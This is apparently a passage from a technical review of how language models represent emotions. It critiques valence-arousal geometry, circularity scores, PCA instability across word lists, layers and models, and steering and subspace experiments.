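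The explanation fits the V-shaped map from Choi and Weber much better. Their distances are based on classifier accuracy, which can't exceed 100%, so they level off just as the distances between members of Congress did. If neutral comments fall in the middle of a gradient from unpleasant to pleasant, a horseshoe would look much like their V, and Isomap could straighten either one. The match with human ratings doesn't settle which shape it is, because those ratings can form a V too.

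The second version of the map used cosine distance, which has no such ceiling, so the ceiling is unlikely to fully explain the arc. But a random walk also produces an arc without any ceiling. The best test would be to check whether the second axis separates emotions that are equally pleasant but differ in arousal, such as contentment and excitement. If it did, it would reflect more than the strength of valence. This comparison is difficult because the Reddit comments lack calm categories.

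### How round is a circle?

Sun and colleagues describe the emotions in their valence-arousal plane as forming a circle, and they measure how round it is. They fit a circle to the 27 points and compute

$$\text{circularity} = \frac{\text{mean distance from the centre}}{\text{standard deviation of those distances}}$$

If every point lay exactly on the circle, the standard deviation would be zero and the score infinite. The highest reported scores are 4.08 for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.13 for Qwen3-8B and 2.76 for Qwen3-14B.

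It is hard to interpret these numbers without knowing what other shapes would score. Consider a round Gaussian cloud, which is densest in the middle and has no ring at all. If its standard deviation along each axis is $\sigma$, the distances from the centre have a mean of $\sigma\sqrt{\pi/2}$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2 - \pi/2}$. The score is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{4 - \pi}} = 1.91$$

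For a filled disc with a radius of 1, the mean distance is 2/3 and the mean squared distance is 1/2. The variance of the distances is thus $1/2 - 4/9 = 1/18$, and the score is

$$\frac{2/3}{\sqrt{1/18}} = 2\sqrt{2} = 2.83$$

The same calculation for a filled square gives 2.69.

| Points | Circularity |
|---|---|
| Gaussian cloud | 1.91 |
| Filled square | 2.69 |
| Qwen3-14B, layer 24 | 2.76 |
| Filled disc | 2.83 |
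| Qwen3-8B, layer 6 | 3.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 31 | 3.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 5 | 4.08 |
| Llama's own ratings of the 27 emotions | 5.7 |

By this measure, the emotions in Qwen3-14B are no more ring-like than points scattered evenly over a disc. Llama's best score matches that of a disc with a central hole slightly more than a third as wide as the disc.

With only 27 points, chance can also affect the score. By a rough calculation, 27 random points from a filled disc would score between 2.1 and 3.9 about 95% of the time. Only Llama's result at layer 5 lies outside this range. Even this comparison favours the reported scores, because two choices raise them. The fitting procedure places the centre where the distances vary least, and the table of results gives each model's score at a different layer. In Llama, the score is almost a quarter lower at layer 31 than at layer 5. A fair null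 model would also fit the centre of each random set and keep the best score from as many correlated sets as the network has layers.

A more basic problem is that an empty middle raises the score whether or not the points go all the way around it. Two compact clusters on opposite sides of the centre, one pleasant and one unpleasant, would score about 4 if the spread of each cluster were a quarter of its distance from the centre. The emotion labels make this arrangement more likely, because Llama rates none of the 27 as close to neutral in valence.

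The circularity score can miss a large gap in the circle. Sun and colleagues fit their axes using Llama's ratings of the 27 emotions, and those ratings have a circularity of about 5.7 when plotted directly, without any activations. Yet about a third of the circle is empty, between sadness and relief, where calm and sleepy states would go. The Gap Test would be the natural formal circumplex test to add, because it measures how evenly the points are spaced.

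The ratings' high score also means that the circle in the activations is partly copied from them, because any axes fitted closely to the ratings take on their shape. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some circular organisation is therefore expected, and they rely on later tests for their main evidence.

### Fitting axes to 27 ratings

How easily can fitted axes copy a shape that isn't there? After centring, the ratings of 27 emotions on one scale are a point in a space of 26 dimensions. A regression on $k$ principal components finds the closest point within a $k$-dimensional part of that space. If the ratings are random, all 26 directions are equally likely, so the regression captures $k/26$ of the squared length on average:

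$$E[R^2] = \frac{k}{26}$$

With all 26 components and no penalty, the researcher could place the 27 emotions anywhere in a plane, such as along a triangle or the outline of a dinosaur, and find two directions in the activations that reproduce those positions exactly. The two directions need not be perpendicular, and making them perpendicular afterwards would only slant the shape.

The penalty in ridge regression limits this freedom. It shrinks the contribution of each component according to the component's size, so the regression behaves roughly as if it had

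$$k_{\text{eff}} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{d_j}{d_j + \lambda}$$

components, where $d_j$ is the sum of squares along component $j$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. A component much larger than the penalty counts almost fully, one equal to it counts as half, and a much smaller one hardly counts.

Sun and colleagues don't report the number of components or the size of the penalty, so readers can't calculate how much of their fit would arise by chance. With about 20 components and no penalty, a fit to random ratings would match Llama's correlation of 0.87 for arousal. With five components, it would reach only about 0.44, and the reported figure would be well above chance.

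Choosing the best single component can also produce a high correlation by chance. If a researcher compared random ratings with all 26 components, the highest correlation would typically be about 0.43 in absolute value, and it would exceed 0.57 about once in 20 attempts. Llama's best single component for arousal has a correlation of 0.54, which is weak evidence if the search covered all the components. Its best component for valence has a correlation of 0.89, far higher than such a search would find in random ratings.

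Two checks would show how much of the fit is real. The researcher could leave out one emotion, choose the penalty and fit the axes on the other 26, predict the missing one, and repeat this for every emotion. Accurate predictions would show that the pattern extends beyond the emotions used to fit the axes. The researcher could also shuffle the ratings among the emotions many times, keeping each emotion's two ratings together so that the circle stays intact. After each shuffle, they would repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, and record the correlation and the circularity. The results would show how round a circle the method produces when the emotions have the wrong ratings.

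The test on 44,728 English words independently checks the axes, though not the circle. It leaves little doubt that the valence axis is real, but the result for arousal is much weaker, so it is unclear how much of the 0.87 came from the fitting.

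## Do the axes survive a change of word list, corpus, layer or model?

One way to test an axis is to change the words, the stories, the layer or the model and see whether it reappears. Several researchers did this in 2026 and usually found valence again, although in one model it matched the first principal component only in the earlier layers. Arousal reappeared much less reliably, partly because the second and third components can be nearly the same size.

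### A replication on Gemma 2 27B

Hollowell repeated Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Gemma 2 27B, a base model that has learned to predict text but has not been trained further as an assistant. Hollowell tried to keep everything else the same. The 171 emotion words, the story prompt, the choice of a layer two-thirds of the way through the model and the human ratings of 45 words all came from the original study. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Hollowell had Claude write new ones to the same design. Hollowell read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly conveyed the intended emotion, but nobody else checked these judgements.

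| Correlation | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B | 95% interval for Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component with valence | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.85 |
| Second component with arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.48 to 0.80 |

Claude's values lie inside Gemma's intervals, so 45 words are too few to show a difference between the models. The first component correlates only weakly with arousal (−0.13), and the second only weakly with valence (−0.02). None of 5,000 shuffles of the human ratings produced a correlation as high as the real ones.

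By these numbers, arousal replicated at least as well as valence. But Hollowell counts only valence as replicated, because an axis also had to stay stable with smaller sets of emotions and at other layers, and arousal narrowly failed this test. The test is stricter than requiring agreement with the original study, which itself describes arousal as a mix of the second and third components. Arousal's failure is therefore not evidence that Gemma and Claude differ.

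Claude wrote the stories in both the original study and the replication, so Gemma's vectors show how Gemma represents emotion in Claude's fiction. Some of the agreement between the models could come from Claude's prose.

### Fewer words

To test smaller sets, Hollowell repeated the PCA with random sets of 27 emotions, the number Sun and colleagues used. Arousal moved off the second component in two of every three sets. The median correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.43, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.19 to 0.65. Arousal also moved off the second component when the PCA included only the 45 words with human ratings.

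Correlations vary more in small samples, but that can't explain such a large drop, so the component's direction must be changing. If the true correlation were 0.67 and the direction stayed fixed, about half of all samples of 27 words would give a correlation between 0.59 and 0.74.

This is probably because Gemma's second and third components explain similar shares of the variance, 13.4% and 11.6%. If the shares were equal, PCA could return any pair of perpendicular axes in their plane. When they are almost equal, a few words can determine which direction comes out first.

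Climate researchers often meet this problem when they apply PCA to weather maps. In 1982 Gerald North and colleagues published a rule of thumb that compares the gap between a component's share $\lambda$ and the next component's share with the standard error of $\lambda$, which is about $\lambda\sqrt{2/N}$ for $N$ independent observations.

When the standard error is as large as the gap, the data can't reliably tell the two components apart. Quadrelli, Bretherton and Wallace (2005), in *On Sampling Errors in Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, worked out how far the components turn towards each other as a result. If $\rho$ is the smaller share divided by the larger one, the typical angle in radians is

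$$\theta \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\rho}}{1-\rho}$$

The table applies both formulas to Gemma's shares. The gap between the second and third components is 1.8 percentage points.

| Words | Uncertainty of the second share | Turn between first and second | Turn between second and third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 171 | 1.4 points | 6° | 31° |
| 45 | 2.8 points | 12° | Undetermined |
| 27 | 3.6 points | 16° | Undetermined |

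Even with all 171 words, the ranges of the second and third shares overlap. With 45 or 27 words, the uncertainty of the second share alone is much larger than the gap between the two shares. The formula for the angle holds only for small angles, so 31° is a rough figure. For the shorter lists it gives a radian or more, so the two components could point almost anywhere in their shared plane.

The first component is twice as large as the second, which makes the valence axis more stable. Even with 27 words, a typical rotation of 16° would lower the correlation of a perfectly aligned axis by only about 4%.

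These calculations assume that the words are independent draws from a large population, but they are not. Quadrelli and colleagues had a similar problem with 168 monthly air-pressure maps, because consecutive months resemble each other. They estimated that the maps were equivalent to about 150 independent ones in the lower atmosphere and 110 in the stratosphere. If near-synonyms made the 171 words equivalent to only 60 independent ones, the uncertainty of the second share would rise to 2.4 points, more than the gap. No formula gives the correct number of independent words, but Hollowell's random selections are more direct evidence, and they fit the rule's predictions.

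Hollowell argues that the length of the list explains why Sun and colleagues found no single component that matched arousal well. The random selections show that 27 emotions are few enough to produce that result, even in a model whose second component matches arousal when the list is long. But list length may not be the only reason, because Sun and colleagues also studied other models, used Reddit comments instead of stories and had hardly any calm emotions among their labels.

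### From layer to layer

Hollowell also ran a separate PCA at each of Gemma's 46 layers. The correlation between valence and the first component rises fairly steadily from around 0.5 in the early layers to a peak of 0.75 at layer 34, then declines in the last few.

Arousal's correlation with the second component is −0.28 at layer 10, 0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26. It stays positive from layer 27 and reaches 0.74 at layer 38. Up to layer 26, arousal matches the first or third component better than the second. This matters more than the changes of sign, because PCA assigns signs arbitrarily and Hollowell had to choose a convention to compare layers. The next table omits the signs and compares the second component with the best combination of the second and third.

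| Layer | Arousal and the second component | Arousal and both components |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 31 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Between layers 26 and 31, arousal's match with the second component rises sharply, while its match with the first two components together hardly changes. The plane of those two components therefore contains nearly as much information about arousal at layer 26 as at layer 31, but in a different direction relative to the components. Adding a component always improves the match a little, but two components unrelated to arousal would typically reach only about 0.2 with 45 words.

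The number of effective dimensions also depends on the layer, even with the same model and stories. The first component holds 43% of the variance at layer 10, about 27% from layer 27 to layer 34, and 42% at the last layer. A first component of 43% means the participation ratio at layer 10 can't exceed 5.4, while at layer 31 it is between 6.4 and 9.6.

### Before the first layer

Some of the geometry exists before the network has processed anything. A model first looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its static embedding, which doesn't depend on the surrounding text. Hollowell averaged these embeddings over the tokens of each story and built emotion vectors from the averages. The similarities among these vectors resemble those at layer 31, with a score of 0.88 where 1 means identical. The first component correlates with valence at 0.48, and the second with arousal at 0.18.

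A good part of the valence axis therefore comes from the words in the stories. Stories about happy characters use pleasant words, and averaging those words is enough to place "happy" near "joyful" and far from "terrified". This strengthens the worry about Claude's prose, because two models given similar stories would share this part of the geometry even if their layers worked quite differently.

Hollowell concludes that the network "has to build arousal for itself". This may be right, and earlier research on word embeddings also found valence but not arousal among the leading components. However, the figure of 0.18 describes only the second component, which is not where arousal appears in layers up to 26. Testing the embeddings' first three components together would show whether arousal is missing or lies in a different direction.

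### Different stories

Van der Ben and colleagues varied both the stories and the model. They had two models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write 1,539 stories about the same 171 emotions, then ran both sets of stories through both models.

The highest correlation between the first component and valence was between 0.72 and 0.83 in all four combinations, close to the 0.81 for Claude. But the two models reached this peak at different depths. In Apertus, valence was almost absent from the first component until about layer 18 of 32 and strong from layer 21 or 22 on. In Gemma-4-E4B, with its own stories, the correlation fell from 0.83 at layer 16 of 42 to 0.14 at layer 17 and never rose above 0.21 again. At the usual layer, two-thirds of the way through, the correlations for Gemma-4-E4B were 0.02 and 0.10, so researchers who examined only that layer might have concluded that the model has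 no valence axis.

The arrangement of the emotions in Gemma-4-E4B changed much less than these numbers suggest. Van der Ben and colleagues compared it between layers using centred kernel alignment, which equals 1 when two arrangements are identical apart from rotation and scale, and found a value of at least 0.73 for every pair of layers. They infer that the model still represents valence after layer 16, but not on the first component. This would happen if two components of similar size swapped places. The published correlations aren't enough to tell whether they did, because they compare valence only with the first component and arousal only with the second.

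The choice of stories made a large difference for arousal. Its correlation with the second component never exceeded 0.21 in either model on stories written by Apertus, but on stories written by Gemma it reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.43 in Gemma. Because the correlation was higher on Gemma's stories in both models, the difference can't be explained by each model processing its own writing best. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories contain more physical signs of arousal, but they have not tested this.

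The nine stories for each emotion came from a pool of 100 topics, so different emotions must have had different topics. Subtracting the average across emotions therefore does not remove the subject matter.

In Apertus, with its own stories, the correlation between the first component and valence stays between 0.0151 and 0.0154 from layer 2 to layer 8. This constancy suggests that one direction unrelated to valence dominates all seven layers. That direction might reflect story length. Van der Ben and colleagues averaged over every token, whereas Hollowell skipped the first 49. In many language models the first token has far larger activations than the others, so including it affects the average of a short story more than that of a long one. If story length does explain the dominant direction, these layers could still represent valence outside the first component.

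### Agreement between models

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence on different models. It compares 12 models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, two from each of six families, as they read the same short passages about 21 emotions. Jeong ranks all 210 pairs of emotions by cosine similarity in each model, then measures how well the rankings from two models agree. This comparison does not use principal components.

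Among the assistant models from five of the families, these rank correlations range from 0.74 to 0.92. In each of these families, the base model and the assistant model made from it correlate at 0.92 or more, so training a model as an assistant barely changes the arrangement. The exception is the sixth family, where the base version of Gemma-3 1B correlates at only about 0.2 with every other model, including its own assistant version. Its activations for unrelated neutral sentences have an average cosine similarity of 0.997, which leaves very little room for differences between emotions. Jeong therefore treats its results as unreliable rather than as a sign of a different geometry.

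The agreement weakens or disappears when the method changes, even within one model. Jeong compared vectors from passages a model reads with vectors from text it writes, and found a rank correlation of 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.09 in Mistral 7B. The correlation was only 0.02 to 0.03 when both sets came from text the model wrote but eight settings differed, including the number of prompts, the layer and the token position. Changing only the numerical precision, from 16-bit to 8-bit, gave a correlation of 0.53 in Llama and 0.22 in Mistral.

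These figures are a strong reason not to compare published studies that used different methods, but they probably overstate how fragile the geometry is. In the precision test, Jeong requested ten stories from each of five templates and had the model always choose the most likely next token, so the ten stories from a template should be identical, leaving only five different texts for each emotion. A small numerical change can also alter one word, which may change the rest of the story, and the test would then be comparing different stories. When Hollowell changed the precision from 16 to 32 bits while Gemma read a fixed set of stories, the vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9999 with the originals.

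One of the eight settings, which average to subtract, also affects the measure of agreement. Subtracting a neutral average instead of the average over all emotions makes no difference to PCA, but it can change the cosine similarities completely.

Much of the agreement that Jeong found between models may depend on giving every model the same text. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* varies the material and the model separately. It compares three models on six emotions, using three sets of stories, two sets of photographed faces, a set of artificial portraits and a set of artificial scenes. The median agreement between arrangements of the emotions was 0.95 when different models received the same material, but 0.66 when the same model received different material. With one set of photographs, disgust was closer to happiness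 and fear was closer to anger, whereas with most of the other material, disgust was near anger and fear was near surprise.

In this study too, valence matched the first component more consistently than arousal matched the second. Arousal matched well for some stories and some images and poorly for others, so the difference between text and pictures doesn't fully explain the variation. But six emotions, which can span at most five dimensions, are very few for such comparisons. A correlation across six points has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant, and by North's rule, each component's share of the variance would be uncertain by 58% of its own size.

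### Has the dimension gone, or only the component?

Most of the evidence against arousal as a dimension of the space concerns how well it matches the second component. A poor match would count against arousal only if the emotion vectors contained no information about it. The information could instead lie along another component or be spread over several.

There is little reason to expect PCA to return one component for each meaningful variable, even with unlimited data. *Empirical Orthogonal Functions* (Monahan, Fyfe and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with a jet stream, a band of fast wind that can change in strength and move north or south. If only its position changes, PCA returns two components for that one variable. If strength changes too, but less than position, the first component combines the two variables, and its score is roughly the strength multiplied by the distance the jet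 has moved. In an emotion space, PCA could similarly split arousal between two components that each contain something else as well.

A better test of arousal would use several components together. Hollowell combined the second and third components at layers 26, 31 and 40, and information about arousal is clearly present there. A fit with more components reached 0.89 at layer 31, but such fits need to be checked on words that were not used to make them. Neither kind of result is available for the sets of 27 words or for van der Ben and colleagues' stories. The low correlations in those cases show that the second component is a poor measure of arousal, but another direction might still measure it well.

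Choi and Weber avoided part of the problem by rotating their map to fit the human ratings, so it doesn't matter which axis of the map holds arousal. The map matched the ratings in all of the last 14 layers of Mistral 7B but in only three of the first 18, where the model's activations barely distinguish the emotions. However, if arousal moved to a third component outside the map, the test would miss it.

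The instability weakens the claim that emotion vectors vary mainly along two axes, because that claim depends on the order and size of the components. In the lecture notes *Details and Variations on Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, Gille advises treating components with nearly equal shares of the variance as a coupled pair. Quadrelli and colleagues likewise advise against cutting off the list between two components whose uncertainties overlap. In Gemma, this would mean keeping only the first component or at least the first three. Two is the hardest number to defend, although nearly every plot of an emotion space uses it.

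Interpreting Gemma's third component on its own also makes little sense, because another word list could rotate the second and third components within their plane and change what each one measures. Hollowell suggests dominance as a natural candidate for the third component but has not tested it. A more stable question is which human ratings the two components can predict together.

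## Does the network use these dimensions, and are they all it uses?

A direction can match human ratings in many models and still have no effect on what those models write. To find out whether a network uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations along it and see whether the output changes. Such experiments show that models use valence, and they give weaker evidence for arousal. Nobody seems to have run the most direct test of whether language models also use the rest of each emotion vector.

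### Variance and use

Suppose a later layer reads the activations $h$ through a weighted sum, $y = w \cdot h$. If component $j$ has direction $u_j$ and variance $\lambda_j$, the variance of $y$ is

$$\lambda_1 (w \cdot u_1)^2 + \lambda_2 (w \cdot u_2)^2 + \dots$$

PCA measures the variances but not the weights. If two components have variances of 25 and 1, the first holds 96% of the variance. But if $w$ is perpendicular to the first component, that component has no effect on $y$, and the second component, which looks small in a plot, produces all the variation in $y$.

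Some large patterns come from the text a model learns from. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) recorded which of 10,000 common words occur in each passage of a large text collection. PCA on the data for the 12 month names gave a circle before any network had processed the data, because certain months tend to occur together. They then trained a small network to compress and reconstruct the data, and it learned the same circle. The network uses this arrangement to reconstruct words. "December" points in a similar direction to "Christmas", so the presence of "December" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". A circle of months in a language model is therefore not evidence that the model uses it to calculate dates.

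Researchers test whether a network uses a direction mainly through steering and ablation. Steering shifts activations along the direction to see whether later layers respond, though it can mislead if it pushes activations further than any real text would. Ablation removes the variation along the direction to see whether the model needs it. If the model holds the same information elsewhere, this may change nothing, which can also mislead.

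Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations disrupts the model, so researchers compare their concept vector with random vectors of the same length. This is a fairly weak control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only 0.016 with any particular direction, so it mostly misses the directions that later layers use. A vector for an unrelated concept would be a stronger control.

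Random directions are also a useful baseline when researchers only read information out of a network. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026), projections onto random directions had absolute correlations of about 0.10 with word ratings, while the valence axis reached 0.74 to 0.78 on one list of positive and negative words. The correlation of 0.23 for Sun and colleagues' arousal axis should also be compared with random directions, not only with zero.

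### Steering the tone of text

Sun and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B as it answered 130 mostly neutral prompts, such as a request to describe someone opening a letter. They pushed the activations in 12 directions around the valence-arousal plane, at every layer and token. A separate model rated the text's valence and arousal from 1 to 5. Without steering, valence averaged 3.05 and arousal 3.29. The table shows the changes under the strongest steering.

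| Direction of push | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Unpleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| Activated | Negligible | +0.50 |
| Calm | Negligible | −0.16 |

Steering along the valence axis worked almost equally well in both directions, but steering along the arousal axis did not. Steering towards pleasantness also raised arousal as much as steering along the arousal axis did.

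Each steering effect has a part that reverses with the direction of the push and a part that stays the same. Half the difference between the effects of opposite pushes gives the reversing part, and half their sum gives the constant part. For the arousal axis, the reversing effect on arousal is 0.33 and the constant effect is 0.17. For the valence axis, these are 0.14 and 0.36. The constant part raises arousal whichever way we push along either axis, and only the push towards calm outweighs it and lowers arousal overall.

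Sun and colleagues reasonably attribute the side effect of valence steering to the V-shaped relation between valence and arousal in human ratings. But strong steering might also make text seem more agitated for reasons unrelated to emotion. Steering along random directions could help distinguish these explanations, but they report no such test for tone.

Steering along the two axes also changed other behaviour, and for this they do report random directions as controls. Nine controls had almost no effect. This is puzzling because some of them lay in the valence-arousal plane, where any direction is a mixture of the two axes and should share some of their influence.

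The steering may also have been too strong. In those other tests, the greatest strength produced text unlike the model's normal output in 29 to 71% of cases with arousal steering and 84 to 94% with steering towards unpleasantness. At less than half that strength, this happened in under 2% of cases. Changes in tone at the lower strength would be better evidence than the figures in the table.

Berg and Kaiser (2026) provide a cleaner test of valence in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They had seven open models write about two meaningless "zones" without any steering. Each model then processed the same text again, with a valence vector added only during the passages about one zone. The model then chose between the zones with the steering off. In five of the seven models, pleasant steering made the steered zone more attractive and unpleasant steering made it less so. Random directions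 of the same length had much smaller effects that averaged close to zero. The text was identical in every condition, so changes in wording can't explain the choices.

But their vector may not measure valence alone. It is the difference between four pleasant states (contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity) and four unpleasant ones (distress, frustration, weariness and dread). The pleasant states are mostly calm and the unpleasant ones mostly activated, so the vector probably includes some arousal.

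### Thirty-five emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with whole emotion vectors instead of axes. They asked it to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64 and turned the choices into Elo scores. They then added an emotion vector while Claude read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

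The steering experiment was repeated with 35 vectors. Without steering, some vectors are more active for activities that Claude prefers, and others for activities it avoids. The strength of a vector's relation to Claude's preferences predicted the effect of steering with that vector, with a correlation of 0.85. This is good evidence that the vectors influence Claude's choices, but it doesn't show which part of each vector is responsible.

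"Blissful" and "hostile" differ in valence and in many other ways. If Claude responded only to valence, pleasant vectors would raise the Elo scores and unpleasant ones would lower them, but the same pattern could appear if Claude also responded to the rest of each vector. An Elo score can only go up or down, so it would hide most differences between, say, guilt and fear.

The words that each vector promotes are more informative. Sofroniew and colleagues multiplied the vectors by the matrix that turns Claude's final activations into word probabilities. The "sad" vector most strongly promotes words such as "grief", "tears" and "lonely", while "guilty" promotes "conscience", "shame" and "blamed". The calculation is linear, so two vectors that lay entirely in the valence-arousal plane and pointed the same way would promote the same words in the same order. If sadness and guilt have similar valence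 and arousal in Claude, the difference between their words must come from outside that plane. However, the calculation skips the layers between the vector and the output, and those layers could change the vector's effect.

### Splitting the vectors

A more direct test would split each emotion vector in two. Let the columns of $U$ be two perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the valence-arousal plane. Any emotion vector $v$ is then the sum of a part in the plane and a remainder:

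$$v = UU^{T}v + (I - UU^{T})v$$

With the plane of Claude's first two components, the remainders make up 59% of the vectors' total squared length. The experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Fit the plane without using the emotions to be tested, so that it can't adapt to them.
2. On new texts, try to identify the emotion from the two coordinates in the plane, and then from the remainder.
3. Steer with the whole vector, the plane part, the remainder and random vectors. Compare them at their natural lengths and again at equal lengths.
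4. Combine the plane part of one emotion with the remainder of another, and ask readers which emotion the resulting text expresses.
5. Remove the plane from the activations while the model reads emotional text. Then remove two directions with the same variance from the remainder instead, and compare the damage.

If the model used only valence and arousal, the part of the vector in the valence-arousal plane would work nearly as well as the whole vector, and the remainder would have no more effect than a random vector. If readers in step 4 identified the emotion from the remainder, two axes would clearly not be enough.

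The test needs emotions that lie close together in the plane. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) suggests pairs that a representation can't distinguish without a particular extra dimension. Fear responds to a present threat and anxiety to a vague future one. Anger responds to a slight against oneself and indignation to the violation of a norm. The measure of success also has to detect the difference. Ratings of valence and arousal, like those in Sun and colleagues' experiment, would miss a change from anger to indignation.

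No published study appears to have run this test on a language model. Sun and colleagues report a hint that the plane is not enough. Although excitement is a high-arousal emotion, adding their excitement vector changed one behaviour in the opposite direction from steering along the arousal axis. But they subtracted neutral text from their steering vectors, so the cause could be something all emotional text shares rather than something specific to excitement.

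The closest experiment is in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026), which studied Moshi, a speech model that listens and speaks at the same time. At one layer, Moshi's vectors for anger, happiness and surprise have cosine similarities of 0.89 to 0.94 with a shared direction, while the sadness vector has a similarity of only 0.25. Kuli removed half or all of each vector's component along the shared direction, then rescaled the result to the vector's original length. The table shows the probability that an automatic classifier assigned to the intended emotion.

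| Vector | Nothing removed | Half removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Happiness | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Surprise | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Sadness | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

With the whole anger vector, the classifier rated the speech as more happy than angry. Removing half the shared component reversed this, but removing all of it left almost no anger. Angry speech from Moshi therefore seems to require both the shared component and the rest of the vector, in the right proportion. Four random vectors of the same length barely changed the emotion of the speech.

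This result suggests that a split test should include intermediate mixtures, since neither part may work alone. But it doesn't settle the question for valence and arousal, because the shared direction is not a valence-arousal plane, although the three emotions that share it are all high in arousal. The remainders are also noisy: vectors for anger from two groups of speakers had a similarity of only 0.65, barely more than the 0.60 between anger and surprise. With that much noise, a weak effect from a remainder doesn't mean that the model ignores the distinction.

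### One feature or two?

If a model does use a plane, the plane could hold two separate features or a single two-dimensional one. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to tell them apart in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates divides it into parts $a$ and $b$ that meet either of two conditions. One is that the parts are statistically independent:

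$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$$

The feature can also be a mixture, in which some points occupy fewer dimensions than the rest. Two crossed lines are a mixture because each point needs only one coordinate once we know which line it is on. A feature is irreducible if no rotation can divide it in either way.

Real data never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations:

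$$S(f) = \min I(a;b)$$

Mutual information measures how much one part reveals about the other, and is zero if they are independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie near zero along any one direction $v$, after a shift $c$:

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,c} P\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{E[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

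A circle is the standard example of an irreducible arrangement. Knowing a point's horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical positions, and rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence. A Gaussian cloud is reducible, even if it is longer in one direction, because its coordinates along the principal components are independent. A V-shaped arrangement is also reducible. If half the points lie on each arm, projecting them onto the direction perpendicular to one arm puts half of them at zero, so the mixture index is at least 0.5.

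The shape of the emotion plane therefore affects whether it contains one feature. Emotions spread evenly around a ring would form a single irreducible feature, while a Gaussian cloud would separate into valence and arousal features. A V shape would be a mixture of a pleasant scale and an unpleasant one. Averages for 27 emotions are too few to estimate these indices well, so researchers would need the activations for individual texts.

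### Circles and their imperfections

Engels and colleagues found circles for the days of the week and the months, then tested whether models use them. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They could shift the model's answer to match another day by changing only the position on the circle to that day's. In suitable layers, this worked nearly as well as replacing the whole activation.

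The experiment shows that later layers read the position of the day or month on the circle, but it doesn't show how they calculate the answer. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B adds months as ordinary numbers. The two results are compatible, because the model could read the month from the circle and then convert it to a number.

The numbers lie on circles too. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, describe an ideal version in which the number $v$ lies at

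$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi v}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi v}{T}\right)$$

on a circle with period $T$. With a period of 5, for example, 3 and 8 have the same position. The relevant periods include 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal addition, but not 12, the length of the calendar cycle. The circle that stands out in a plot of the months is therefore not the one that the model uses for the sum.

The model's circles are less tidy than ideal ones. Todd and colleagues asked Llama which month comes a given number of months after another, up to 95. Llama was always right when the starting month's number plus the number of months added was 12 or less, but its overall accuracy was only 36.3%. Ordinary training on correct answers raised this to 71.9%. Training that moved the activations towards ideal circles, without using the answers, raised it to 73.3%.

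Untidy circles alone don't explain the model's errors, though the circles may still play a part in the calculation. When the researchers copied the improved circles into the original model, its accuracy rose only to 37.3%, and copying a random subspace of the same size had just as little effect. They recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions in which training had changed the activations most. Training on the circles had evidently changed something outside them that the model needed.

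Gurnee and colleagues' curve of character counts is a similar case from another task. In Llama the curve is a helix, and training only on its ideal shape reduced the average error in placing line breaks from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the task reduced it to 4.6, so improving the shape helped, but less than ordinary training did.

*Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that steering along a curve works best where the representation is strongly curved. If emotion spaces are nearly flat, as Choi and Weber concluded, steering emotion along a straight line should work about as well as steering it along a curve.

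### What a subspace keeps and what leaks out

Naowarat and colleagues propose four measures for judging a concept subspace. They train simple classifiers on the activations inside and outside the subspace. They use separate data to find the subspace, train the classifiers and test them.

| Measure | What it tests | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy for the concept inside the subspace | High |
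| Leakage | Accuracy for the concept outside it | Low |
| Purity | Error rate for another concept inside it | High |
| Interference | Error rate for the other concept outside it | Low |

Researchers who can read valence from a plane have measured only retention. In the BERT experiment on gender, a second method, designed to erase concepts, found a different subspace. It retained as much information about gender as the leaky subspace but left almost none outside. Different subspaces can therefore have equally high retention, and the geometry inside one may not appear in another.

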